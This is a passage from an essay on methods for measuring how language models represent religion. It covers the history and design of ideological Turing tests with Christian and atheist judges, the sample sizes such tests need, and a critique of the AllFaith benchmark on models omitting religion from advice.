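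CEFE-AI makes a weaker claim in its slides, that models "don't monotonically improve" in their knowledge of religion, and includes a chart of accuracy over time on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine. BYU Magazine's *Schooling AI on Faith* (2026) describes a multiple-choice exam on dozens of religions in which newer and larger models were generally more accurate, though accuracy varied between models, between versions, and even between websites and apps. All three accounts could be true if accuracy dips after a release and then recovers, or if the dip mainly affects one faith. As of early December 2026, the consortium does not appear to have published a paper with the figures.

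Such dips are plausible and may have nothing to do with religion. *Beyond Questions* (2026) asked nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, for facts about 200 randomly chosen subjects. Factual knowledge improved overall, but some newer models did worse than older ones on a measure that combines the share of a model's facts that are correct with the share of known facts it gives.

To show that new versions lose knowledge of religion in particular, the consortium would have to ask every version the same questions through the same channel, along with equally obscure questions about a secular subject, such as the history of the humanist movement. With 1,300 questions and accuracy near 80%, a drop of more than about three points between versions would be hard to attribute to chance. The researchers should also count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because otherwise a version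 that had only become more cautious would seem to have lost knowledge.

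## Running an ideological Turing test

An insider panel can score an answer for fidelity and charity, and it can also try to tell whether the writer shares the panel's position or is only pretending to. This second task is called the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a computer from a person in conversation.

### Caplan's challenge

Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on the economics site Econlib in June 2011, in reply to Paul Krugman. Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, thought the opposite was closer to the truth among social scientists. He argued that nobody gets a PhD from a leading economics department without learning Keynesian arguments, but that it is easy to get one without learning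 libertarian arguments.

Caplan proposed a test of how well people can pass as their ideological opponents. He would enter a chat room with five liberal social scientists, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and an audience of libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, but Krugman did not accept.

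Caplan also wanted to compare people in the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a philosopher's theory would mean little. Similarly, if the human impostors in a test of a model are random members of the public, the model may beat them just because it was trained on more theology than they have read. Impostors who have studied some religion or philosophy are a more useful comparison.

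Caplan also hoped the test would provide evidence about which positions are true. In his view, a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it accurately and still reject it. That inference requires that those people could have been persuaded, so a model's score is not evidence about whether Christianity or atheism is true.

### Libresco's tests of Christians and atheists

Leah Libresco, an atheist blogger who later became a Catholic, soon asked through Econlib for partners and judges for a religious version of the test. The physicist Sean Carroll described the resulting test in *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* on Preposterous Universe. Libresco wrote one set of questions for atheists and another for Christians, and recruited people from both groups to answer both sets, so each person wrote one sincere entry and one fake. Readers then voted on each entry.

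The Christian questions covered the writer's best reason for being a Christian, what would make them stop believing in God, why they accepted Christianity over other religions, and how they read the Bible. The questions appear with one of the entries in Patheos' *Christian Answer #5* (2011). Judges chose among "Christian", "Lean Christian", "Lean Atheist" and "Atheist".

In *Christian Round Winners*, Libresco published the votes of 93 Christians and 85 atheists on 15 supposedly Christian entries. The table averages the vote percentages and leaves out one writer whom Libresco listed as both atheist and Christian.

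| Entries written by | Christian judges who thought the writer was Christian | Atheist judges who thought the writer was Christian |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Christians | 58.5% | 52.9% |
| Six atheists | 49.3% | 55.2% |

The Christian judges accepted real Christians somewhat more often than fakes. The atheist judges accepted the fakes slightly more often, so their votes give no evidence that they could tell the two apart. Letting outsiders judge would therefore make imitation look easier than it is. Libresco counted only the imitated side's votes when she named winners, as she explained in Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012).

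Results for individual entries differed far more than the averages did. Libresco's fake entry convinced 78% of the Christian judges, more than any real Christian did, while another atheist convinced only 23% and one real Christian convinced 30%. Libresco wrote as a Catholic who thought Christianity explained why people fall short of what they ought to be. In the entry, she recommended C. S. Lewis and argued that reformers should stay inside the Church.

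The real believers did better the next year. In Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* for 2012, the three most convincing entries all came from sincere Christians, at 88%, 86% and 85%. The top two atheists reached 68% and 60%, and the next best reached 38%. According to the biographies in Patheos' *Pencils Down, Masks Off* (2012), five of the six atheists had themselves grown up Christian or been Christians for much of their lives.

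Atheist judges had more trouble recognizing their own side. Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners* (2013) reports that in that year's atheist round, two Catholics posing as atheists got the highest shares of "Very Likely Atheist" votes, 42% and 36%. All five real atheists came next, starting at 28%, and the remaining Christians came last, so the judges did spot most of the impostors.

In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco wrote that Christians did much better than atheists at faking in the first year partly because the atheist questions were boring and easy to guess. Stranger questions in the second year drew more varied answers, and some atheists accused each other of being fakes. A test of models needs questions that are equally revealing on both sides. Libresco considered asking how a couple should decide whether to marry, a question that Christians and atheists can both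 answer and that doesn't prompt either to recite a creed.

### The tells that judges used

One Catholic posing as an atheist in 2011 did very well, partly because he mentioned enjoying the webcomic *SMBC*. Many atheist judges apparently thought no Christian would like it.

After voting, Caplan described on Econlib the cues he had used. He took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist and dwelling on the problem of evil as a sign of a fake, since he had rarely heard atheists make much of it. Ilya Somin, an atheist, replied that the problem of evil is probably the strongest argument against God's existence. The atheist philosophers J. L. Mackie and William Rowe would have agreed that it was important, so Caplan's rule would have counted against both of them.

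Other readers looked for mentions of Darwin or checked how the writer capitalised "God". One counted the answers that mentioned Jesus, the Pope or the Bible. These rules might work on some entries, but they test vocabulary and habits rather than understanding.

Researchers should ask judges to name the sentence they based their vote on, then check each supposed tell against the answer key. If judges often cite the problem of evil as a tell, but real atheists raise it as often as impostors do, the judges have a mistaken picture of atheists. Asking judges how sure they are is less useful, since American partisans' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*.

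### Evidence on models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed test in which religious believers and atheists judge a model's attempts to write as a member of each group, though several studies cover parts of the problem.

The study closest in form to an ideological Turing test is *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which Google DeepMind listed among its publications in August 2026. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and some by language models, guessed the source of each, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They did not prefer human justifications overall, and in especially hard moral cases they preferred the machine's. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed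 a machine had written it, whether or not one had.

These participants were looking for a machine, whereas judges in an ideological test look for someone who does not hold the position. The result still matters because a model could state adherents' position perfectly and still fail if they can usually recognise machine prose and treat it as insincere.

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), an early study of how language models imitate groups, GPT-3 took the part of American partisans and listed words to describe the opposing party. Its lists closely resembled those from real partisans. But this compares groups as a whole, and a model can match a group's overall mix of words without being able to write even one paragraph that a partisan would accept as written by a fellow partisan.

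*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) deals more directly with religion. Models role-played the participants of an earlier experiment and matched their initial confidence in religious and scientific claims. When a trusted expert then called the mechanism behind a claim "a mystery", real people lost confidence in the religious claims, but the models' confidence in them held steady. The models also lost more confidence in the scientific claims than people did. The simulated believers apparently separated faith from science more sharply than real believers do. A test made up of single answers would not detect this difference, because it appeared only when the beliefs were challenged.

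Models also adjust to whoever is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics and found that every model with enough data shifted towards liberal positions when a biography identified the user as liberal, and towards conservative ones when it identified the user as conservative. Building one side's premise into a question also moved the models' stance, by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale. A Christian who gets a convincing Christian answer may therefore be seeing a model adapt to a Christian user, which is a different skill from stating a position on request.

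### A procedure for a model

The same adherents should judge answers from all four sources. The table uses Christianity, and a second panel would judge answers about humanism or another matched secular position.

| Source | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Christians writing sincerely | Shows how often judges accept the real thing |
| Humanists writing as Christians | Shows how hard the imitation is for informed people |
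| The model writing as a Christian | Gives the result for the model |
| The model rewording a sincere Christian answer | Shows whether judges are reacting to machine prose |

The reworded answers express a Christian's ideas in the model's prose. Libresco's tests did not need them because every impostor was a person. If judges reject the reworded answers as often as the model's own, the problem is probably style. The original writers should check the rewording before judges see it, since the model might also have weakened the argument.

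All answers should be written in plain paragraphs, with the same limit of about 200 words. An editor should correct spelling in the human answers, because Garcia and colleagues found that typos, length and first-person pronouns all influenced people's guesses about the source. They found that cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" also influenced guesses. This is a problem for secular panels, because sincere utilitarians often use such words and an editor can't remove them without changing the reasoning.

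Matching reduces these cues but will not eliminate them. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the best models can identify machine writing from a single sample. The judges here are people, who notice less, so the remaining style cues matter only if these judges respond to them.

It would be best to tell judges that some writers do not hold the position, but not that some are machines, and to explain the full design afterwards. Judges who know that some writers are machines may spend their time trying to spot them.

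In the comments below Libresco's account, one reader was sure that an entry was sincere because it mentioned the writer's time in seminary, which he didn't expect an atheist to have the nerve to make up. A model will invent such details if the prompt leaves room for them, so the simplest rule is to ask all writers to give reasons and leave out autobiography. But many evangelicals treat personal testimony as a central part of explaining their faith, so a researcher might allow testimony on one question and report those answers separately.

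The prompt should name the position and leave out the user's own beliefs. 404 Media reproduces a prompt that could be adapted from a 2026 study by Herbold and colleagues, who had language models imitate speakers in public debates. They told the model to answer only as the person, without an introduction, in about 200 words and a conversational tone. Here, "a Reformed Christian" would replace the speaker. Naming a famous theologian instead would also require the model to imitate an individual's style. Models given simple prompts and few samples have had difficulty doing this, according to the review of earlier work in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026).

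A more detailed prompt can change the result. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes an ordinary Turing test in which models told to adopt a specific personality fooled judges more than half the time. The researcher should test both a short prompt of the kind users write and a detailed one, and report which prompt produced each result.

Finally, each judge should see the answers in a random order. In 2012 Libresco gave every entry its own survey, and the number of voters fell sharply as readers got tired. Her single long survey in 2011 avoided this and let her calculate each judge's accuracy, but she needed a link from a popular blogger to find enough people willing to finish it. Paying judges to read a short, random selection of answers solves most of these problems.

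### How many judgments a test needs

Let S be the percentage of sincere answers that judges accept as sincere, and M the percentage of the model's answers that they accept. If judges read equal numbers of each,

gap = S − M

detection rate = 50% + gap / 2

Judges who accept sincere and fake entries equally often have a detection rate of 50%, even if they accept nearly everything. In Libresco's 2011 Christian round, the acceptance rate was 58.5% for sincere entries and 49.3% for fake ones. This gap of 9.2 points corresponds to a detection rate of 54.6%.

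Suppose 40 Christian judges each read five sincere answers and five by the model, mixed with some from the other two sources. That makes 400 relevant judgments. If half are correct, the 95% interval is

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 50% ± 4.9 points

This treats the judgments as independent, but some judges are more accurate than others, so ten judgments from one person contain less information than ten from different people. With a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same judge, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45. The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 1.45, about 1.2, to 5.9 points.

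Judgments of the same answer are also correlated, because some fakes are much more convincing than others. Libresco's 2011 percentages imply a correlation of about 0.11. If the 400 judgments cover 40 answers, with ten judgments each, the factor becomes 1 + 9 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.11 = 2.44, and the margin is 7.7 points.

The number of answers therefore matters a great deal. The Christian judges in 2011 cast about 1,300 votes on the 14 entries in the table above, but those votes carried no more information than about 120 independent ones. The 9-point gap has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so the test is weak evidence that Christians can spot atheists in general. Using 80 answers with five judgments each, instead of 40 with ten, would reduce the margin of error for the model's test to 6.7 points. The judges would do no extra reading, but the test would need twice as many writers.

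### Comparing the religious and secular gaps

Here is an invented result from two panels. The first three columns show the percentage of answers that each panel accepted as sincere.

| Panel | Sincere adherents | Human outsiders | Model | Outsiders' gap | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 70 | 48 | 58 | 22 | 12 |
| Humanist | 55 | 51 | 50 | 4 | 5 |

Compared with human outsiders, the model did well as a Christian and slightly worse than average as a humanist. Its gap was 12 points with the Christian judges, against 22 for the outsiders, and 5 points with the humanist judges, against 4 for the outsiders. The smaller gap for humanism doesn't show that the model writes better as a humanist, because the humanist judges could barely tell humanists from anyone else.

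Real tests could easily produce this pattern. Christians share scriptures, creeds and services that an outsider can get wrong, while atheists share little beyond denying that God exists, and the atheist judges of 2013 were unsure even about answers from other atheists. A small secular gap may therefore mean only that the secular test is easy. Comparing the model with outsiders helps, but the result depends on the outsiders' backgrounds, which the researcher should at least record. If the humanists grew up in church and the Christians never studied humanism, the two groups are not equally skilled.

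The 7-point difference between the model's gaps is far too small to interpret at this scale. A margin of error of 7.7 points on a detection rate means about 15 points on a gap, because the gap is twice the distance from 50%. The difference between two independent gaps has a margin of 15 × √2, or about 22 points. To get that below 10 points, each panel would need about five times as many judges and answers. A study with only 400 judgments per side can detect a model that is hopeless at one position and excellent at the other, but not differences much smaller than that.

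### Why chance detection is not enough for a pass

A small study can easily produce a detection rate that does not differ significantly from 50%. If ten judges each read the same ten answers, the margin of error is about 15 points, so an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of 65%. At that rate, judges accept sincere answers 30 points more often than they accept the model's.

The researcher should therefore decide beforehand how high a detection rate to accept. Suppose the limit is 60%, and the model passes only if the whole interval lies below it. With 400 judgments and the margin of 7.7 points, an observed rate of 50% passes because its interval runs from about 42% to 58%. An observed rate of 55% is inconclusive because its interval, roughly 47% to 63%, includes both chance (50%) and rates above the limit. The limit is a matter of judgment, and a developer who sets it after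 seeing the results can nearly always find one that the model meets.

Judges who aren't paying attention will score 50%, the same as judges who can't tell the model's answers from human ones. The test should therefore include a few deliberately clumsy fakes, such as an answer from a supposed Catholic who thinks the Immaculate Conception refers to the conception of Jesus rather than of Mary. If informed Catholics accept that answer as real, their scores reflect inattention more than the model's ability.

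Judges can miss real differences between sincere and fake statements. In the Experimental History study, 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to one of the parties, with half of them lying about which one. Another 746 partisans read 16 statements each. Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from fake ones, and both groups called too many statements real. Yet a statistical model trained on the text got about 70% right by using differences that the readers had missed.

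Those differences might be trivial, such as sentence length, or they might reflect a weaker understanding of the position. Researchers whose judges do no better than chance should train a similar classifier and check which features it uses. The partisans' task was also easy, because most American adults have heard what both parties think about abortion and immigration, while few Christians could say what a Kantian thinks about promises.

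### Jargon and stereotypes

A model can sound like an insider by using a group's *shibboleths*, the words and customs that identify its members, and models have read an enormous number of them. In her successful fake, Libresco didn't need to reason from a doctrine to mention the Body of Christ or the fourth-century dispute over whether the Son is of the same substance as the Father or only of similar substance.

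Much of this advantage disappears if an editor puts in-group terms into plain English in every answer, including the sincere ones. "Disordered love", for example, could become "loving lesser things more than greater ones". If the model passes the original test but fails the edited one, it passed because of the jargon. Some terms have no plain equivalent, and a Thomist could fairly complain that a version without "privation" is no longer quite Thomist, so the edited test should supplement the original.

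Stereotypes are harder to deal with. One reader of Libresco's account pointed out that the best strategy is to write roughly what a typical Christian would say, with a few small departures to seem real. Sincere Christians who want judges to believe them have the same incentive, so sincere writers and pretenders may both end up imitating a typical Christian. Libresco replied that she had told sincere writers to be honest, but honest writers still choose what to mention, and judges are less likely to believe the unusual ones. In 2012, two real Christians convinced only 35% and 21% of Christian judges. Libresco wondered whether her fairly conservative Christian readers had marked down less conservative believers.

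A model that always writes as the most typical believer would do well with judges who expect stereotypical answers, but it would misrepresent other believers. Researchers can check for this by asking the model for 20 Christian answers to one question and comparing their range with that of answers from 20 real Christians. They should also have the model write as members of smaller groups, such as progressive Anglicans, and have people from those groups judge the answers. It would also help not to pay sincere writers by the number of people they convince, since that gives them a reason to play to the stereotype.

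### Judges who misjudge their own side

In 1972 Robyn Dawes and colleagues had supporters of the Vietnam War (hawks) and opponents (doves) write statements of their own views and of each other's. According to a summary quoted by Econlib, hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of 40 statements written by doves, but also 11 of 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected nine of 40 statements by hawks and eight of 40 by other doves. So doves rejected 20% of the statements written by their own side, and hawks about 28%.

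Writers can also misjudge how convincing their own entries are. Eve Tushnet's sincere Catholic entry was the most convincing of 2012, but she wrote on Patheos that it felt fake to her. She had avoided her usual examples and phrases to hide her identity, and said she would normally have put things very differently.

The procedure compares the model with sincere adherents rather than with a perfect score because judges also reject some sincere answers. If they reject 30% of those, they can't be expected to accept more than about 70% of the model's. The comparison corrects for judges who are too strict or too lenient with everybody, but not for judges with a mistaken picture of their own side, because a model that has learned the same picture will fit it better than real people do. If Christian judges accept 60% of sincere Christians' answers and 75% of the model's, the detection rate is about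 42%. Researchers should treat that result as a warning that the model may be reproducing a stereotype, not as an especially good pass.

Using better-informed judges from a wide mix of schools of thought reduces the problem. The researcher can also show the judges the answer key afterwards and ask whether they would change their minds about any sincere answers they had rejected. Their replies would help separate badly worded answers from views the judges had not known their own side held.

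### Imitation without understanding

A model might pass by reproducing what Christians usually write without being able to reason as a Christian would. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), who built a formal version of the test for people in *The Ideological Turing Test*, accept that a test of mimicry cannot show what the person taking it believes. This is not a serious limitation when measuring a model's answers, since a user who asks for the Thomist view of suffering does not need the model to be a Thomist. But the user does need reasoning that still works when the question changes, and a single 200-word answer is poor evidence of that.

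Caplan's original design was better in this respect because the voters could ask whatever they liked for an hour. Libresco replaced the conversation with essays and later wanted to try chat logs. To test a model, judges could ask two or three follow-up questions, with a delay before every reply so that speed does not reveal which respondent is the model. At least one question should challenge the belief, for example by asking a Christian what they would make of a prayer that went unanswered for years. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* suggests that models are weakest when a belief is challenged, although it measured confidence ratings, not conversation.

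Judges could also ask about an unfamiliar case. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, researchers asked models how the political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick would make a world of sentient geometric shapes just, then graded the answers like student essays. A few models showed what the researchers considered a remarkably sophisticated understanding of the theories. It is unlikely that anyone had already published an answer for the models to repeat. A religious version could ask what a Reformed theologian and a Kantian would say about promises made by a species that forgets everything each winter. Adherents would have to answer the same question, since it may be unfamiliar to them as well.

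A model that handles follow-up questions and unusual cases as well as adherents do has shown the depth that matters to a user. A panel of Christians or humanists cannot settle whether it understands anything in some further sense, which is a disputed question in the philosophy of mind.

### Which part of charity the test captures

A charitable account of a view must argue for it strongly and be acceptable to its adherents. The ideological Turing test measures something close to acceptance, because adherents reject caricatures and arguments that nobody on their side would use. Caplan also wanted people to state opposing views as persuasively as their proponents do, but the test does not measure argument strength, because judges vote only on who they think is sincere, and many sincere people argue badly.

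Libresco's winning fake, for example, said that the historical evidence about the resurrection could not settle the question to anyone's satisfaction, and that history was not what converted the writer. Many Christians would accept this as a fellow believer's view. An apologist who thinks the historical case is Christianity's best argument would accept it too, but would wish the writer had said something else.

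Brand and colleagues used a measure slightly closer to charity. Their 600 writers gave reasons for and against their own position on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. An impostor passed if people who held the imitated view agreed with the impostor's reasons at least as much as with reasons from their own side. Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, a summary of the research, gives pass rates of 54% to 71%. If the bar was average agreement with sincere reasons, about half of sincere writers would also have passed, so the impostors did at least as well as sincere writers. But the researchers asked for reasons a person might give, not good ones, because they wanted to measure perspective-taking rather than skill in argument.

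To measure how strong a case the model can make, the researcher has to change both what the writers are asked to do and what the judges vote on. Sincere writers, outsiders and the model should all try to make the best case they can. After guessing who is sincere, judges should also choose the answer they would most like to represent their view. They could guess that the model is not sincere, because its prose sounds like an outsider's, and still choose its answer. For a user who wants to hear the best case for a position they don't hold, this choice matters more than the guess.

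## Measuring how often models leave religion out

In an ideological Turing test, the researcher tells the model which position to take. People who ask a chatbot how to save a marriage or comfort a friend rarely name a position, so what the answer covers depends on the model. Answers to these questions need a separate measure, because tests of accuracy don't detect what an answer leaves out.

However, any answer leaves out most of what it could have included. A short reply to a widow who can't sleep may omit prayer, but it will also omit Epicurus's views on death, humanist funerals and the rules for survivors' pensions. A researcher needs a standard for what should have appeared before calling any of these omissions a fault. That standard could come from the public's expectations, experts' judgment or users' own wishes, but these won't always agree.

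David Wingate and colleagues at CEFE-AI, the consortium behind the conversion study, chose the public's expectations. Their paper, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, defines omissive bias as a model's systematic failure to bring up a substantively relevant perspective. (Psychologists use the similar term "omission bias" for a preference for inaction over action.) The idea comes from media studies, where George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in 1976 that appearing in the media signifies social existence and that absence amounts to "symbolic annihilation".

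### The AllFaith study

The researchers started with WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between users and ChatGPT, and used simple rules to extract about 1.2 million possible questions. Qwen 3.5, an AI model, cut these to about 4,500. GPT-5 then cut them to about 1,100, translating them into English and adding missing context where necessary. The researchers picked 205 by hand and added 138 from faith communities: 60 from Latter-day Saint materials, 28 from a group of Jewish technologists, 26 from Notre Dame and 24 from Baylor. The questions concern religion only indirectly, such as "How do I recover from the worst heartbreak?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?"

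A survey company then recruited 1,125 US adults, who each rated ten of the 343 questions, so each question received about 33 ratings. Participants rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 (definitely not) through 3 (maybe) to 5 (definitely yes).

The final benchmark, AllFaith, contains the 150 questions where models' answers differed most from people's expectations. The researchers sent each question once to 27 models, without a system prompt. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer from 0 (no religion) to 4 (predominantly religious). The researchers gave full credit to any score above 0, so an answer passed if it even briefly mentioned a religion, religious practice or religious leader.

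The average score was 0.084, meaning about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Most models were close to 0.1. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often than the others, but it also had by far the highest Asymmetry in the conversion study, so a model can bring up religion often and still treat religions unevenly.

Axios published figures for several themes, using the results of 14 models.

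| Theme | People who expected religion | Model answers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

The first column gives a share of people and the second a share of answers, so the two percentages need not match. If 55% of people expected religion in the answer to each family question, a model that followed the majority would mention it every time. If only 45% expected it on each ethics question, the same model would never mention it there. The researchers warn that the human and model scales are not directly comparable.

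The human percentages also depend on how the researchers converted a five-point scale into a yes or no, and the paper does not give the cut-off. People's average rating was about 3, or "maybe", so the result could change considerably depending on whether "maybe" counts as a yes. BYU said in its announcement of the research that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethics questions. An average of "maybe" is weaker than that, and the table does not show a majority for the ethics theme.

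Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and models' mentions of religion was 0.257, with a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.35. The squared correlation is 0.066, so differences in expectation account for about 7% of the variation in how often models mention religion. Models therefore respond only slightly to the same features of a question that people do.

Even this figure may understate how well models distinguish questions where religion is relevant from those where it isn't. People's ratings varied little from question to question, which limits the correlation. Adding practical questions, such as how to fix a leaking tap, would raise it, because people don't expect religion in those answers and models don't mention it.

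### How the choice of questions widened the gap

If a benchmark selects questions because they show a large mismatch between what people expect and what models say, its average mismatch will be large. Suppose that for each of six questions, half of the people surveyed expect the answer to mention religion, and models mention it in 60%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% of their answers. The average gap is 30 points. If the benchmark keeps only the three questions with the largest gaps, the average rises to 47 points, even though people's expectations and the models' answers are the same.

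Chance adds to this effect. If 63% of a question's 33 raters marked it as calling for religion, that figure has a margin of error of about 16 points. Some questions will have made the final list because their raters happened to be unusually inclined to see a need for religion, and a new group would probably rate them lower. A researcher can prevent this by using half of the ratings to choose the questions and the other half to report expectations.

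Benchmarks often leave out questions that every model passes, since those can't show improvement. This is reasonable for tracking progress, and a later model's score on AllFaith can fairly be compared with 0.084. But the 150 questions are a poor basis for estimating how often models omit religion when people ask for advice, and the paper gives no average score for the full pool.

The full pool was selective too, because the team instructed Qwen and GPT-5 to keep a question only if religion "likely SHOULD be part of the answer". Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that 5% to 7% of the questions the team looked at were requests for personal guidance. If that share applies to the 1.2 million candidates, they included at least 60,000 such requests, but the first filter kept about 4,500 questions.

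The survey gives some idea of how strict the filters' standard was. The questions had either passed the filters because a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion, or been contributed by faith communities. Americans on average answered "maybe" on these questions. GPT-5 was also one of the 27 models tested. If it mentioned religion about as rarely as most of the others, it usually left religion out of answers to questions that it had classified as needing it. Recognising that religion is relevant when asked is evidently a different ability from bringing it up unasked.

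### Whether grief questions draw more religion or less

According to the paper's abstract, models mention religion more readily in answers about meaning, death and truth than in answers about grief, marriage, family conflict and addiction. The same claim appears in the discussion, which lists grief among the lowest-scoring subjects. The results section reports nearly the opposite, with grief among the higher-scoring themes and meaning and purpose among the lower-scoring ones.

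Axios' figures support the results section, since its 16% for grief and 5% for ethics are the top and bottom of the models' range across themes. The gap between people and models is almost the same for grief (43 points), family (45) and ethics (40), although Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, followed the abstract and reported that it was especially visible in practical situations such as grief.

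The way the researchers selected the questions could explain the contradiction. The discussion uses category names that differ from the nine themes of the final benchmark, so it may describe the full pool of 343 questions. For example, models might mention religion 60%, 40%, 0% and 0% of the time on four abstract questions, and 10% of the time on each of four practical ones. They would then mention it more often on the abstract questions, by an average of 25% to 10%. If half of the people surveyed expected religion on each of the eight questions, and the researchers kept the four with the largest gaps between that share and the models' rate, they would keep the two abstract questions at 0% and two practical ones at 10%. Among the questions kept, models would mention religion more often on the practical ones.

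Whatever the cause, the result for grief could easily change. The final benchmark contains only ten grief questions, so a single question on which every model mentions religion would add ten points to the average. Testing whether models treat religion as philosophy rather than as practical help would require many more questions of each kind, from a pool not selected for mismatch.

### What the survey and the judge counted

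The survey asked people to imagine questions that "may come up in conversation between two ordinary people". It did not mention AI or ask what people wanted to hear. An American atheist may expect a neighbour to mention God after a death but not want a chatbot to. This could explain why even non-religious respondents gave moderate ratings, which the researchers take as a sign that people widely recognise religion as relevant. The instructions also described the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have made people think of religion before they read any of the questions.

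Some accounts of the study confuse what respondents expected with what they found appropriate. In a report in America Magazine, the researchers said that models avoided religion even where "many users indicated they might find them appropriate". Respondents had rated what they expected in a conversation between people.

The closest evidence about what people want suggests that many would prefer models to leave religion out. Pew Research Center found that 73% of Americans think AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. But that question is a poor match for whether models should mention religion, because someone might object to a chatbot's advice about faith but welcome a reminder that a priest could help with grief. Americans were divided about secular help too, with 46% saying AI should play at least a small role in mental health support.

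In a survey by Gloo and Barna, a Christian research company, one in three adults considered AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth*. Barna also reports that large majorities of Christians worry about AI misinterpreting scripture or replacing God. People's trust in AI therefore doesn't reliably show whether they want it to bring up religion.

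The judge's scores also have problems. One user felt they had made many mistakes over the past year and asked what to do. GPT-5.4 suggested, among other things, talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor" if the mistakes involved serious harm or overwhelming shame. The paper presents this answer as containing no religion and reports a score of 0. Yet under the judge's instructions, a passing mention in a list of options scores 1, which would have earned full credit.

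The models averaged 0.04 on that question, or one of the 27 answers. Crediting GPT-5.4's answer too would raise the average to 0.07. Someone could defend GPT-5.4's 0 by arguing that a spiritual advisor need not be religious, but a standard this low depends on the judge treating borderline phrases consistently. The paper reports no comparison between the judge and human readers.

An example on CEFE-AI's slides shows that an answer can get full marks for a brief mention of religion. A model's long reply about what makes life enjoyable received 5.0, the top score on the version of the scale used in the slides. The stated reason was its reference to Buddhism, a single clause saying that a certain kind of contentment is central to Buddhism, Stoicism and many contemplative traditions. A Buddhist panel might give that clause a low score for depth, but the researchers say they measured only whether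 religion appears.

Some items on the list of religious ideas are also found in secular thought, which makes it harder to compare religious and secular reasoning. Both the survey and the judge's instructions give "moral laws" as an example, alongside God and commandments. Kant built a secular ethics on the moral law, so a Kantian answer about adultery could count as religious. The paper's description of the standard also includes meditation, which many people practise for non-religious reasons.

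### Repairing the test

A better test would start with a random sample of requests for personal advice. The sample should keep questions to which religion seems irrelevant, because they show whether a model mentions religion too often. AllFaith cannot detect that fault, since a model that ended every answer with "Religious traditions also discuss this" would get a perfect score.

In this invented example, a survey has found 100 questions on which most people want religion mentioned and 100 on which most do not.

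| Model | Mentions religion when wanted | Mentions religion when not wanted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| B | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| C | 8% | 2% | 6 points |

Model A would score highest on a test like AllFaith, but it does not distinguish between the two kinds of question. Model B distinguishes between them best. Model C distinguishes between them a little, although it nearly always leaves religion out.

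The survey should describe the situation the test covers. It could ask: "You put this question to an AI system that knows nothing about your beliefs. Would you want the answer to mention religious ideas, practices or leaders?" The choices could be "yes", "only as an offer to say more", "only if I ask" and "no". The middle choices matter because many people might reject religious advice but accept an offer of it. A survey with 100 questions and 100 ratings for each would need 10,000 ratings, slightly fewer than AllFaith used. It would reduce the margin of error for each question from about 17 points to about 10.

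Studies should report results separately for people who practise a religion and people who don't. In the AllFaith survey, the more religious respondents were, the more religion they expected in the models' answers, so the overall figure partly reflects who took part. All the respondents were American, and the same questions might produce quite different ratings in Denmark or Indonesia.

Both the survey and the judge should also count secular philosophical frameworks in the same way. An answer would pass if it named any secular school, thinker or community, such as utilitarianism, Aristotle or a humanist group. Wingate and colleagues write that models offer philosophical frameworks for meaning but rarely religious ones. They base this on informal experiments and did not count the results. The consortium has published four sample answers, which give a first impression.

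| Question | Score for religion | Secular schools or thinkers named |
|---|---|---|
| What makes life enjoyable? | Highest | Aristotle, Stoicism, the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl |
| I made many mistakes last year. What should I do? | Lowest | None |
| I'm having an affair with my co-worker. Do I need to stop? | Lowest | None in the published summary |
| How old is the universe? | Lowest | None |

The answer that mentioned religion also named secular thinkers, and the other three named neither. The published summary of the answer about the affair covers company policy, office gossip, stress and the devastation to families. It contains neither a religious argument against adultery nor a Kantian argument about broken promises. Four examples chosen as illustrations can't establish a pattern, but a full count might show that models avoid moral traditions in general when people ask for practical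 advice. If models instead named secular schools in 40% of answers and religions in 8%, that would be much stronger evidence that they neglect religion in particular.

Advice that names no tradition, such as seeing a therapist or using common sense, belongs in a third category, separate from religious and secular reasoning. If advice to see a therapist is classed as secular, nearly every answer will be too, although a Catholic may give the same advice. The count can't determine whether such advice expresses a secular outlook of its own, which some researchers call procedural secularism.

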